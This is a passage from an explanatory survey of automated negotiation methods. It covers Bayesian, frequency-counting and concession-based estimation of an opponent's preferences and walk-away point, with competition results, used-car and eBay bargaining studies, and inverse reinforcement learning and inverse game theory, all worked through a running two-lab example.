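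Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the complete method in two small negotiations. In one, a dealer and a buyer had opposite preferences on all four issues. As the dealer, the Bayesian agent reached a deal worth 0.83 to itself and 0.76 to the buyer. A strategy that treated the buyer's issue weights as equal reached 0.78 and 0.77, while one that used no information about the buyer's preferences reached only 0.64 and 0.56. In a negotiation with ten issues, the scalable variant stayed about as close to the Pareto frontier as the equal-weights strategy did. Every agent in these tests faced the same kind of counterpart. Hindriks and Tykhonov measured the deals and left the accuracy of the learned preferences to later work.

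### Counting what changes and what recurs

Frequency models need far less computation than Bayesian models and have done better in tournaments. *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the most popular version, which comes from a competition agent called HardHeaded. This version is based on the assumption that a negotiator rarely changes its position on an issue it cares about and often asks for the values it likes.

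HardHeaded starts by giving every issue the same weight. It compares each of the counterpart's offers with the one before, raises the weight of every issue whose value stayed the same, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. It scores each value within an issue by dividing the number of times the counterpart has asked for it by the count for that issue's most requested value.

Suppose North uses this method and raises each unchanged issue by 0.1.

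| | Machines | Space | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After offer 2 (space and staff unchanged) | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| After offer 3 (machines and staff unchanged) | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| South's true weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The method correctly ranks staff first but puts machines and space in the wrong order. The mistake happens at the third offer, when South asks for no machines, as it did in its second offer, so the method treats South's demand for machines as being as stable as its demand for staff. The method can't distinguish an issue on which South is holding firm from one on which South has already conceded everything.

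The value scores have a similar problem. South has asked for all the machines in one offer and none in two, so "none" scores 1 and "all" scores 0.5. The model then estimates that South's second offer is worth 1 to it and its demand for everything only 0.84. North would know to correct this because it knows that South wants more of each resource, but an agent without that knowledge would not.

Smith, another competition agent, instead bases an issue's weight on how often the counterpart asks for that issue's most common value. In its simplest form, this rule gives machines and space weights of 0.29 each and staff 0.43. CUHKAgent uses only the values, without issue weights.

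### When counting works

Three offers are too few for a fair test of a frequency model. Suppose instead that South sent hundreds of offers, each chosen at random from the six deals worth at least 0.75 to it. All six give South the whole staff, three give it all of the space and three give it half, and they divide the machines in every possible way. From one offer to the next, South's demand for staff would never change, its demand for space would stay the same half of the time, and its demand for machines would stay the same a third of the time. HardHeaded's rule would settle at weights of about 0.56 for staff, 0.27 for space and 0.18 for machines, which are close to the truth. The value scores would be less accurate, because South would seem not to care how many machines it got.

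This random South meets the conditions under which HardHeaded's designers expected counting to work. Tunalı and colleagues list three: the counterpart keeps its offers within a utility range that narrows and may steadily fall, it explores different deals instead of repeating a few, and it concedes least on the issues it values most. They also describe common strategies that violate each condition.

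Some agents make offers whose value to them rises and falls. AgentK, which won the 2010 Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, picks any offer above its current minimum. Consecutive offers may therefore differ greatly in value to it, so an opponent who compares them can mistake a random fluctuation for a concession.

Other agents repeat offers to avoid revealing their preferences. Each repetition raises all the weights by the same amount, and rescaling then brings them closer together. If South repeated its third offer ten more times, the estimated weight for staff would fall from 0.38 to 0.34. With enough repetitions, all three weights approach one third.

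Agents may also concede on an important issue late in the negotiation and make up for the loss by asking for more on several minor ones. HardHeaded's method would treat this as evidence that the important issue mattered little.

Tunalı and colleagues propose a remedy for each problem. Their model compares blocks of offers instead of single ones, using a statistical test to decide whether the counterpart's demands on an issue have changed. It raises the weight of the unchanged issues only if the counterpart seems to have conceded on another issue, which prevents repetition from evening out the weights. Updates also shrink over time, to 97% of full strength halfway through the negotiation and 41% when nine tenths of the time has gone. To limit the effect of repetition on the value scores, the model adds one to each count and takes the fourth root, so a value that has appeared 15 times scores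 only twice as high as one that has never appeared.

They compared this model with HardHeaded's in 3,200 negotiations, covering eight subjects and five kinds of counterpart. One measure of accuracy was the rank correlation between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when the order is perfect and around 0 when it is no better than chance. HardHeaded's method scored between 0.32 and 0.58, depending on the counterpart, and the new model scored between 0.63 and 0.78. The largest improvement, from 0.32 to 0.78, was against IAmHaggler2011, an agent that often repeats its offers.

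HardHeaded estimated the utilities of whole deals much better than it estimated weights. Against IAmHaggler2011, the correlation between estimated and true utilities across all deals was already 0.88. An agent can therefore be roughly right about which deals its counterpart likes while misjudging which issues matter most to the counterpart. That misjudgment matters because an agent uses the order of the issues to choose its trades. The new model needs enough offers to fill its blocks, so it would be of little use in a conversation where people exchange ten offers.

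### Reading the size of a concession

HardHeaded's rule records that South changed its demand for space, but not the size of the change. A third approach estimates issue weights from the size of each concession, usually assuming that negotiators give up most on the issues that matter least to them. In one version that Baarslag and colleagues describe, an issue's weight is 1 minus the fraction of its range that the counterpart has conceded.

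Between its first and third offers, South concedes all of the machines, half of the space and none of the staff. From these concessions, the rule gives machines a weight of 0, space 0.5 and staff 1, or 0, 0.33 and 0.67 after rescaling. It gets the order right because it measures from South's opening demand, so it still counts machines that South has already given up. But it also implies that machines are worthless to South, and it requires North to know which direction South prefers on each issue and what range is negotiable.

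The table compares the estimates that these methods would draw from the same three offers.

| Method | Machines | Space | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| South's true weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Bayesian, complete list | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Bayesian, weights learned separately, then rescaled | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Counting unchanged issues | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Counting each issue's most common value | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
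| Size of concession | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The complete Bayesian list comes closest, but under the most favourable conditions. North knew the three weights and only had to assign them to resources, and its targets matched South's behaviour exactly.

*Learning an Opponent's Preferences to Make Effective Multi-Issue Negotiation Trade-Offs* (Coehoorn and Jennings, 2004) points out that the link between the size of a concession and the weight of an issue can change as time runs out. Early on, a small concession suggests that the issue is important. Close to the deadline, a large concession may suggest the same, because the negotiator could be making a final sacrifice to save the deal.

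They therefore learn the link from past negotiations, using kernel density estimation. Each past case contributes a small bell curve centred on the size of a concession and the weight of the issue it was made on. Adding up the curves gives a smooth estimate of which weights have tended to go with which concessions, and the agent builds a separate estimate for each point in time. During a new negotiation, it looks up the counterpart's latest concession and takes the average of the likely weights.

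Coehoorn and Jennings tested the estimates by using them to choose a single counteroffer that left the agent's own utility unchanged. Late in a negotiation, an agent that knew the counterpart's true weights found an offer worth 0.83 to the counterpart. Agents using estimated weights reached between 0.80 and 0.83, compared with 0.71 for random weights. Early in a negotiation, the agent demanded so much utility that it had few offers to choose from, and estimated weights did no better than random ones. Adding errors of up to 0.1 to the true weights made no significant difference, which suggests that estimates can be moderately wrong and still be useful for choosing a counteroffer this way.

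The technique needs data from relevant cases, though not a formula relating concessions to weights. The simulated counterparts that supplied the data all based their concessions on elapsed time, with different degrees of patience, so the pattern would not hold for a negotiator that reacts to the other side's offers. The database must also include past counterparts' weights, or good estimates of them, but few negotiators disclose their weights even after a deal.

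Some methods infer only the order of a negotiator's preferences, without estimating numbers. Baarslag and colleagues give the example of a negotiator that asks for items X and Y and later for X and Z. If it makes its best offers first, it must value Y more than Z. Similarly, South gave up machines first, then gave up space before staff, so North could infer that South values machines least and staff most. That conclusion is correct here, but North would reach the wrong one if South liked to open with a generous concession.

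The Bayesian and frequency models described so far do not use refusals, which are also evidence of a player's preferences. Suppose South proposes a deal and North returns it with only the division of staff changed. If South refuses, North has some reason to think that the change matters to South. Baarslag and colleagues describe an algorithm that narrows down a set of acceptable deals by treating every offer from the counterpart as a positive example and every refusal as a negative one. The algorithm requires few assumptions about strategy but is likely to recover only part of the counterpart's preferences. It would also give wrong results for a player that refuses acceptable deals in the hope of getting better ones.

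### What recent agents use

The choice between counting and Bayesian updating depends partly on how many values each issue can take. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent*, consider frequency methods suitable only when every issue has a limited set of values. A seller might name a different price in every offer, so there would be no repeated values to count. Their agent negotiates over continuous quantities, so it uses Hindriks and Tykhonov's triangular functions to estimate preferences and a separate statistical model to predict the counterpart's next offer. It uses both to simulate how the negotiation might continue.

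Competition agents continued to use counting well after HardHeaded. *ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that came second in one league of the 2022 competition, with an average utility of 0.724, 0.001 behind the winner. ChargingBoul counts values to estimate what each deal is worth to its counterpart. It estimates the counterpart's strategy separately, with two statistics that it calculates after each negotiation and uses when it next meets the same player.

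One statistic measures how late the counterpart starts to make new offers. ChargingBoul splits the record of offers in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the later half contains more, it adds one to the score and repeats the comparison within that half. It classifies the player as Boulware if the score is 5 or more, which means that the later half contained more distinct offers in five successive splits, down to the last 1/32 of the record.

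The other statistic uses the same procedure to measure whether the offers became more valuable to ChargingBoul. A player that is not Boulware counts as a Hardliner, which hardly concedes at all, if its score is 2 or less, and as a Conceder if its score is higher. Neither statistic depends on an estimate of the counterpart's payoffs, so errors in that estimate can't affect the classification.

ChargingBoul uses its preference estimate only against Boulware players, and only in the last 3% of the time or less. At that point it will go back to the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and less than an estimated 0.6 to the counterpart. It uses the estimate to prevent very unequal deals, whereas Hindriks and Tykhonov's agent uses one throughout to look for better trades. In an unofficial rerun of the tournament, ChargingBoul came first with an average of 0.742.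 It still came first when the organisers removed every agent's learning mechanisms, so its results are weak evidence for the value of its opponent model.

Shymanski's description of ChargingBoul dates from December 2025, but the agent reflects competition practice in 2022. More recent research has turned to agents without a separate table of weights or counts, including policies trained by reinforcement learning and language models that take the history of offers as text input. TERMS-Bench still describes the agent's task in Bayesian terms, using probabilities over counterpart types, and the same updating rule can take in a counterpart's words as well as its offers. But the players in TERMS-Bench negotiate only over price, so there are no issue weights to learn.

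## Estimating the point at which the other side walks away

So far, North has known that South would get 0.5 by walking away and has had to work out South's weights. Suppose instead that North knows South's weights but not its reservation value. The Pareto frontier stays the same, because South's reservation value doesn't affect which deals waste value. But North no longer knows how far along the frontier it can push South.

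| South's reservation value | Best deal for North that South should accept | North's utility | South's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | North gets machines, space and half the staff | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | North gets machines and space | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.7 | North gets machines and half the space | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.85 | North gets machines only | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The reservation values also determine whether any deal is possible. If North had an alternative worth 0.7 and South had one worth 0.85, none of the 27 deals would satisfy both labs.

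A player's weights affect every trade-off it offers, but bargaining may end without revealing its limit. If South settles for 0.75, North learns only that South's limit is no higher than that.

### Working back from an asking price

Most research on this problem concerns bargaining over a single price. A seller's reservation price is the lowest it would take, and a buyer's is the highest it would pay. If the buyer's reservation price is higher, they can agree on any price in between.

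In *Bayesian learning in negotiation*, Zeng and Sycara (1998) proposed what Baarslag and colleagues call the oldest and most popular way to estimate the limit. The agent again applies Bayes' rule, but each hypothesis is a possible limit, and the behaviour model is a rule about asking prices, such as "sellers usually ask for 17% more than they would accept".

Suppose South is selling North a used server, and South's limit, the lowest price it will accept, is $400, $500 or $600. North believes sellers usually ask for about 25% more than their limit, and gives such a price a probability of 0.35. It gives 0.10 each to a price close to the limit and a price about 50% above it, and 0.05 to a price almost 90% above it. South asks for $750, then $625, then $610.

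| South's limit | Starting probability | After $750 | After $625 | After $610 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| $500 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| $600 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| North's average estimate | $500 | $560 | $540 | $518 |

The opening price is 25% above $600, so North at first thinks $600 is the most likely limit. If $600 is South's limit, South's later prices approach it while North's estimate moves away from it. The error comes from applying a rule about opening prices to later ones. Zeng and Sycara note that the markup would probably shrink as bargaining continued, and that an agent could learn it by the same kind of updating, but they kept the 17% rule fixed in their experiments.

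Those experiments used 500 random pairs of limits, all of which left room for a deal. Agents that did not learn conceded 1.5% at a time. Zeng and Sycara scored each deal by multiplying the two players' gains and dividing by the square of the distance between their limits, so a price halfway between the limits scores the maximum of 0.25.

| Who learns | Average score | Proposals exchanged |
|---|---|---|
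| Both | 0.22 | 24 |
| Neither | 0.18 | 34 |
| Only the buyer | 0.15 | 28 |

When only the buyer learned, it gained more than when both sides learned, but the score was lower because the split was less even. The players' total gain was no smaller. Learning also shortened the bargaining. But a deal was possible every time, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent could use the method to recognise when no deal is possible.

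### Concession curves and hidden deadlines

Instead of using a fixed markup, an agent can model how the counterpart's price changes over time. For a seller, the standard formula for time-dependent concession becomes

p(t) = p₀ − (p₀ − r)(t/T)^(1/e)

Here p₀ is the opening price, r is the seller's limit, T is its deadline and t is the time so far. The seller concedes late if the exponent e is below 1 (a Boulware strategy) and early if e is above 1 (a Conceder strategy). The agent chooses the values of r, T and e that best fit the curve to the prices it has seen, usually by minimising the sum of the squared differences.

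Different limits can produce the same curve. Suppose South opens at $1,000 and drops its price by $10 every round. It could have a limit of $800 and a deadline of 20 rounds, a limit of $700 and a deadline of 30, or a limit of $600 and a deadline of 40. A slow concession may therefore mean that South has plenty of time or that its limit is close to its opening price.

More offers don't help North separate South's limit r from its deadline T, because the two affect the price only through (p₀ − r)/T^(1/e). With enough offers, North can work out this value and the shape e, but every pair of r and T that gives the same value fits equally well. North can rule out the $800 limit only when South asks for less than $800, which under this formula is also when South passes the 20-round deadline.

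If North knows the deadline, it can calculate the limit, and vice versa. Several methods that Baarslag and colleagues describe use this link, either by assuming a public deadline or by deriving one unknown from an estimate of the other. Yu, Ren and Zhang (2013) treat both as unknown. Their agent starts with probabilities for different deadlines and limits, fits curves by regression, and updates the probabilities based on how well the fitted offers match the real ones. They say the agent learns the possible range of the counterpart's private information, which is a suitably modest aim because updating can't distinguish between pairs of deadline and limit that predict the same offers.

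Late concessions make the task even harder. With e = 0.2, a seller has given up only about 3% of its range halfway to the deadline. If it opened at $1,000, it would now be asking about $994 with a limit of $800, or $988 with a limit of $600. Rounding or randomness in its prices could hide that $6 difference.

A buyer who fits this curve also assumes that the seller's concessions depend on time. If the seller instead matches the buyer's concessions, it will slow down whenever the buyer does, and the buyer will mistake the effect of its own behaviour for information about the seller's limit. One method in Baarslag and colleagues' survey therefore first tests whether the counterpart's offers depend on time, on the other side's behaviour or on its remaining resources.

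### A competition with one unknown

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) isolated this problem in a 2024 challenge. Under the rules in ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), each agent knew its own utility function and its counterpart's, but not the counterpart's reservation value. Agents met the same counterparts repeatedly but could not save information between negotiations, so they had to estimate the reservation value again each time.

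Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025) report in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results* that the 21 teams tried most of the available methods. One agent used curve fitting and linear regression, another used Bayesian learning, and another used a neural network. But most agents waited until the last moment to act. The rules did not reduce the value of a late deal, so agents lost nothing by waiting. Waiting also gave the other side few concessions to learn from.

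The winner, Shochan, had an average utility of 0.405, just ahead of the runner-up's 0.404. It also won a separate category for deals close to the Nash point. Its distinctive feature was that it took the type of scenario into account. When its concessions would benefit the counterpart more, it conceded gradually instead of waiting for the deadline. The published results rank agents by the deals they made, not by the accuracy of their estimates, so they can't show which way of estimating a limit works best.

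### What acceptances and refusals prove

A player's replies can put bounds on its limit without assuming anything about how fast it concedes. Suppose North offers South $550 for the server. If South accepts, its limit is at most $550, provided it never sells at a loss. If South ends the negotiation, its limit is at least $550, provided it never walks away from a price it prefers to no deal.

If South refuses and asks for $610, North learns much less. South's limit could be $580, or it could be $400 with South holding out for more. The counteroffer shows only that South would take $610, assuming it would honour its own proposal. So a refusal sets a lower bound on a seller's limit only if the seller has given up on getting a better price.

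Accepting and leaving both end the negotiation, so they can't help North with this seller, but a record of many such replies could help with the next one.

### Hidden values in the used-car trade

In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) used this reasoning to study about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The buyers were used-car dealers, and the sellers were other dealers or large institutions such as banks and rental companies.

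Each seller sets a secret reserve price before the auction. If the bidding stops below it, the highest bidder can bargain with the seller, usually by phone. The auction price is the first offer. The seller can accept it, quit or ask for more, and the two sides then take turns until one accepts or quits.

Larsen used the auction to estimate what buyers would pay. Bidding stops when the second-highest bidder drops out, and a sensible bidder drops out when the price reaches what the car is worth to them. Larsen could therefore work out the distribution of buyers' values from the final prices and the number of bidders, after allowing for differences between the cars.

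For sellers, he used only the reply to the first offer. Let F(p) be the share of sellers who value their car at p or less. Then

share who accept p ≤ F(p) ≤ 1 − share who quit at p

The gap between the two bounds is the share of cases in which the seller makes a counteroffer or the buyer declines to bargain, since neither shows whether the seller's value is above or below p. Among cars sold by dealers, three quarters of the attempts ended with the seller's first reply, which helps limit the gap. At an auction price $1,000 below what the car's characteristics predict, Larsen estimates that between 56% and 80% of sellers valued their car at less than the price.

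This "value" is a reservation value, because it includes what the seller expects from trying to sell the car again elsewhere. The bounds do not depend on a theory of how the players bargain, but they require buyers' and sellers' values to be independent once the car's characteristics are taken into account. They describe a population of sellers, not any particular one. A buyer could use them as starting probabilities for the next negotiation instead of guessing.

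Larsen used both sets of values to estimate how often bargaining failed when a deal was possible. For cars sold by dealers, about 35% of negotiations ended without a sale, and in roughly half to two thirds of those failures the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. These lost deals cost the two sides 17–23% of the gains they could have made together, compared with 12–20% for cars sold by institutions.

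Larsen's comparison with an ideal bargaining procedure suggests that the difficulty of guessing the other side's limit may not fully explain these failures. Even the best procedure would lose some gains because the players' values are private. For dealers' cars, that unavoidable loss was only $9–59 per negotiation, and actual bargaining lost another $377–1,123. Larsen can't say whether the extra loss comes from the rules of alternating offers, the strategies players have settled into, or practical limits that the ideal procedure ignores.

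Consumer bargaining also often fails. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, a 2020 study of over 25 million eBay listings, found that a third of bargaining interactions ended in immediate agreement, while most ended in delay or disagreement. Freyberger and Larsen (2024), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, found that 37% of eBay negotiations for the median product ended in impasse. They put bounds on buyers' and sellers' values under several sets of assumptions. The weakest set requires only that players accept and reject offers rationally, and a stronger one adds that players with higher values make offers at least as high as those with lower values. Extra assumptions can narrow the bounds, but the narrower bounds are reliable only if those assumptions hold.

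### How likely South is to accept each deal

When the labs bargain over several issues, North needs a probability of acceptance for each deal, not a single price. If North knows South's weights, it can calculate these probabilities from its beliefs about South's reservation value. Otherwise, it can estimate the probabilities from past behaviour.

Baarslag and colleagues describe a method that uses a database of negotiations with people whose preferences are known. If a person proposed or accepted a deal, the method counts that deal as acceptable to them. It then uses kernel density estimation to estimate the probability that each of the other deals is acceptable. Another method gives more weight to recent offers, because near the deadline a player may accept a deal that it would have refused at the start.

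Suppose North thinks the four reservation values in the opening table are equally likely and has time for one offer. The expected utility of an offer is the average of North's payoff if South accepts and its fallback payoff if South refuses, weighted by the probability of each response.

| What North asks for | North's utility | Probability that South accepts | Expected utility if North's fallback is 0 | Expected utility if North's fallback is 0.5 |
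|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines, space and half the staff | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| Machines and space | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Machines and half the space | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Machines only | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

North should ask only for the machines, which South is sure to accept, if it has no fallback, but should take a chance and ask for the space as well if it has a fallback of 0.5. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) make the same point in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* with two friends choosing a restaurant. They also give an algorithm for planning a series of offers. It repeatedly adds the offer that raises expected utility the most, then orders the chosen offers from best to worst for the agent making them.

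If North had no fallback and time for three offers, the algorithm would start with "machines and space", then ask for half the space and finally for the machines alone. Florijn and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds the best series of offers when the acceptance probabilities stay fixed, but in North's case a refusal would change them. If South refuses the first offer because it is worth less than South's reservation value, that value must be 0.7 or 0.85, and the chance that South accepts the second offer drops from 0.75 to 0.5. The three offers are then worth 0.79 to North on average, compared with 0.81 if the probabilities were fixed.

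Even that correction assumes that South refuses only deals below its limit. If South's reservation value is 0.5 and it turned down the first offer hoping for a better one, North would wrongly rule out the true value and give away office space it could have kept.

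## Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse game theory

When North misreads South's refusal and gives away office space, it does so because its rule for how South decides is wrong. In the methods described so far, a designer writes that rule in advance, such as a falling target or a fixed markup. Inverse reinforcement learning and inverse game theory try to derive the rule from South's payoffs instead. They assume that South plays at least fairly well given its payoffs, then search for payoffs that would make its actual moves good ones.

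### Bargaining as a Markov game

Both approaches start from a full description of the game. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule for how actions lead from one state to the next, and a reward for each player. The labs' negotiation fits this form:

- **State.** The deal on the table and the number of rounds left, which also determines whose turn it is. With ten rounds there are about 270 states.
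- **Actions.** Accept the deal on the table, or propose any of the 27 deals.
- **Transitions.** A proposal replaces the deal on the table and passes the turn to the other lab. An acceptance ends the game.
- **Rewards.** Nothing until the end. If a lab accepts deal x, North gets U_N(x) and South gets U_S(x). If time runs out, each gets its reservation value.

North knows everything on this list except South's rewards. If it also knew how each lab would reply to every proposal, it could work back from the deadline to find the expected value to South of any move, which is called Q. In the last round, South compares the current offer with its reservation value. One round earlier, the Q of an offer depends on how likely North is to accept it.

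### Matching what South asks for

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning (Ziebart et al., 2008) applies the noisy choice rule to whole courses of play, so courses that are better for the player are more probable. The method describes each deal by observable features φ(x) and treats utility as a weighted sum of them. Here, the features are the shares of machines, space and staff that South would get. The unknowns are three numbers θ, each equal to the consistency β times an issue weight.

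Suppose first that every offer is a separate noisy choice among the 27 deals. The log-likelihood of T offers is then

ℓ(θ) = Σₜ [θ·φ(xₜ) − log Σ_y exp(θ·φ(y))]

where the inner sum runs over all the deals. The gradient shows how to change θ to make the offers more probable:

∇ℓ(θ) = Σₜ φ(xₜ) − T·E_θ[φ]

E_θ[φ] is the average share of each resource that the model predicts South will request. If South asks for more staff than the model predicts, the algorithm raises the number for staff. It stops when the predicted shares match the observed ones. Of the many probability distributions that would match them, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it is the most spread out and adds the fewest assumptions to the data. In a game with several steps, the features add up along each course of play and the inner sum covers every possible course.

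The table applies the simple version to South's three offers from the earlier example. South first asked for everything, then gave up the machines, then also gave up half of the space.

| | Machines | Space | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share South asked for | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Share the model expects when θ is 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average gradient per offer when θ is 0 | −0.17 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
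| Best-fitting θ | −1.0 | 2.5 | no finite value |

The order is right, but the numbers are absurd. They imply that South dislikes having machines and that its desire for staff has no limit. South asked for all the staff every time, so a larger θ always fits better. It also gave up the machines twice, and the model cannot represent a player that gives something up to win the other side's agreement.

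### Adding prior beliefs

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning avoids such extremes by starting from probabilities for the possible payoff functions:

P(U | moves) ∝ P(U) × Πₜ P(moveₜ | stateₜ, U)

If North keeps its list of six hypotheses and sets β to 5, South's three offers raise the probability of the true weights from one sixth to 0.56. The same offers gave 0.71 under Hindriks and Tykhonov's falling target. Both results come from this formula, and only the last term differs. Hindriks and Tykhonov's model is therefore a special case of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning in which the falling target is a hand-written behaviour model.

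In the standard version, the last term comes from planning. The probability of a move is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q depends on the deadline and the likely replies. If the labs changed the number of rounds, the predictions would change too, whereas a designer would have to reset the falling target. But a person who concedes a little each round out of habit may follow that target more closely than the plan.

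### When South's best move depends on North

To calculate Q, North has to know what replies South expects, because these can change South's best offer even when its payoffs stay the same. Suppose South can make only one more offer. If it thinks North will accept any deal worth at least 0.6 to North, South should ask for all the space and staff, which is worth 0.9 to South. If it thinks North will reject anything worth less than 0.75 to North, it should ask for the staff and half of the space.

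Single-agent methods treat North as part of the environment, like the rules of the protocol. That works if North follows a fixed strategy that South knows. But North wants to estimate South's payoffs so that it can change its strategy, and that would change South's best moves too.

The problem is clearer in a smaller game. The labs have agreed that North gets the machines and South gets the staff, so only the office space is left. Each lab simultaneously chooses either to insist on all of it or to yield. If both yield, they split the space, and if both insist, the negotiation fails. Each cell of the table lists North's utility first.

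| | South insists | South yields |
|---|---|---|
| **North insists** | 0, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 |
| **North yields** | 0.6, 0.9 | 0.75, 0.75 |

If North always insists, South should yield, because 0.6 is better than 0.5. If North always yields, South should insist. An observer who saw only the first case and ignored North's insistence might conclude that South doesn't care about office space.

In another equilibrium, both labs vary their choice, with North insisting 60% of the time and South 20%. At these rates, each lab expects the same payoff whether it insists or yields, 0.72 for North and 0.66 for South. South therefore yields 80% of the time without preferring to yield. Its 20% rate of insisting depends on North's payoffs, because it is the rate that makes North indifferent between its two choices. North's 60% rate likewise depends on South's payoffs. A method that used only South's choices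 would wrongly attribute them to South's own preferences.

### Payoffs that make the play an equilibrium

Inverse game theory considers all the players at once. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The observer therefore looks for payoff functions that satisfy, for every player i and every alternative action a,

E[Uᵢ(observed play)] ≥ E[Uᵢ(a, the others' observed play)]

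Because the frequencies are observed, each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown payoffs. Any payoff function that satisfies all of these inequalities could explain the play.

Let South's weight on staff be s, its weight on space be w and its reservation value be r. If North always insists and South always yields, South's condition is s ≥ r, which means that the staff are worth at least as much to South as walking away. The condition does not limit w, so South could value the space at any amount.

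The mixed equilibrium reveals more. By insisting, South gains half of the space in the 40% of cases where North yields, and loses s − r in the 60% where North insists. South uses both actions, so they must be equally good:

0.4 × w/2 = 0.6 × (s − r), or w = 3(s − r)

South's true values satisfy this equation, since 0.3 = 3(0.6 − 0.5). But so do very different values, such as a weight of 0.6 on space, 0.3 on staff and a reservation value of 0.1. If North already knows that South's reservation value is 0.5, only one of its six hypotheses fits.

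Prior knowledge mattered as much in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014), which studied a simulated game of soccer. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is always the other's loss. The observer knew both players' complete strategies. The method gave a payoff function a likelihood of 1 if those strategies were its unique equilibrium and 0 otherwise, then chose the most probable function with a likelihood of 1. An agent that relied on the inferred payoffs had no chance of winning with the weakest priors, but with the strongest it did essentially as well as with the true payoffs. Knowing which payoffs tend to rise and fall together mattered more than a good initial guess of their average level.

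### From inequalities to working methods

*Computational Rationalization* (Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell, 2011) extended the maximum-entropy approach to games. It replaced best actions with regret, which is how much a player would have gained on average by switching from one action to another. Players in the model may coordinate through a shared signal, as drivers do at a traffic light. An equilibrium with such a signal is called a correlated equilibrium, and Nash equilibrium is a special case.

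Waugh and colleagues assume that each player's utility is a weighted sum of known features, with weights the observer doesn't know. Their method therefore requires the predicted behaviour to involve no more regret than the observed behaviour, whatever the weights are. This requirement can be written as a set of linear conditions, and the method selects the prediction with the highest entropy among those that meet them. The calculation also produces numbers that can serve as estimates of the weights. The players don't have to be in exact equilibrium, because the method only limits regret to its observed level. It can also predict play in a new game with the same features, if preferences that imply low regret in the old game also imply low regret in the new one.

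Without some restriction, the number of unknown payoffs grows with every combination of actions and soon becomes unmanageable. *Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) considers games in which a few parameters determine all the payoffs. Given a correlated equilibrium of such a game, its algorithms find utilities consistent with that equilibrium in polynomial time. Additive utility is such a restriction, because three weights determine South's payoff from all 27 deals. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) also assumes that utilities are linear in known features, and applies this assumption to traffic.

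Several weights usually fit the data, so some methods add a rule for choosing among them. In another paper called *Inverse Game Theory*, Cui and colleagues (2025) present a method for games with many players that chooses the "incenter" of the weights that fit. The incenter of a triangle is the centre of the largest circle that fits inside it. Choosing the weights in a similar way keeps the estimate away from the limits of what the data allow, which makes it robust to small errors in the observed behaviour.

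Yu, Song and Ermon's multi-agent adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (2019) deals with games too large to write out as tables. One set of neural networks generates moves for the players, while a second set, which contains an estimate of each player's reward, learns to distinguish those moves from recorded ones. Training improves both sets together. The method assumes that each player makes a noisy best response to the others. To use it for bargaining, North would need recordings of experienced negotiators and a simulator to practise in.

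### Why noise helps

A perfectly rational South would reveal little about its payoffs in the game over office space. It would always insist if North insisted less than 60% of the time, and yield if North insisted more. Each rate North tried would therefore give only an inequality that South's payoffs must satisfy.

If South instead follows the noisy choice rule and North insists with probability p, then

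log(P(insist)/P(yield)) = β[(1 − p)w/2 − p(s − r)]

With β = 5, South insists 59% of the time when p is 0.3 and 41% of the time when p is 0.9. These two rates give North two equations, which it can solve to get β × w/2 = 0.75 and β × (s − r) = 0.5. North then knows that half of the space is worth 1.5 times as much to South as having the staff rather than walking away.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) proves a general result of this kind for games in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Learning the follower's payoffs can be statistically or computationally intractable if the follower is perfectly rational, but becomes efficient if the follower's choices are noisy. A proposer and a responder in bargaining resemble this leader and follower. But to measure a rate of 59% accurately, North would have to play the same game hundreds of times and accept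 the failures that insisting causes.

### What current methods guarantee

Virk and colleagues recover both payoffs and consistency from play in which two players make noisy best responses to each other. Their estimator has four steps:

1. Count how often each player chooses each action.
2. Take the logarithm of each action's frequency relative to a reference action. The noisy choice rule turns these logarithms into linear equations, as in the office-space game.
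3. Solve the equations by least squares. This gives the payoff weights divided by the amount of noise.
4. Separate the two by fixing the overall size of the weights.

The estimate is unique if the equations contain enough independent information to determine every weight and the players do not choose all actions equally often. Otherwise, the method can return a set of possible answers. Virk and colleagues tested it on random games with ten actions per player and five unknown weights. After 10,000 observations, the average error was 0.12, measured against a weight vector of length 1. An existing method had an error of 0.14 when given the true level of noise, 0.50 when given half that level and 1.04 when given double.

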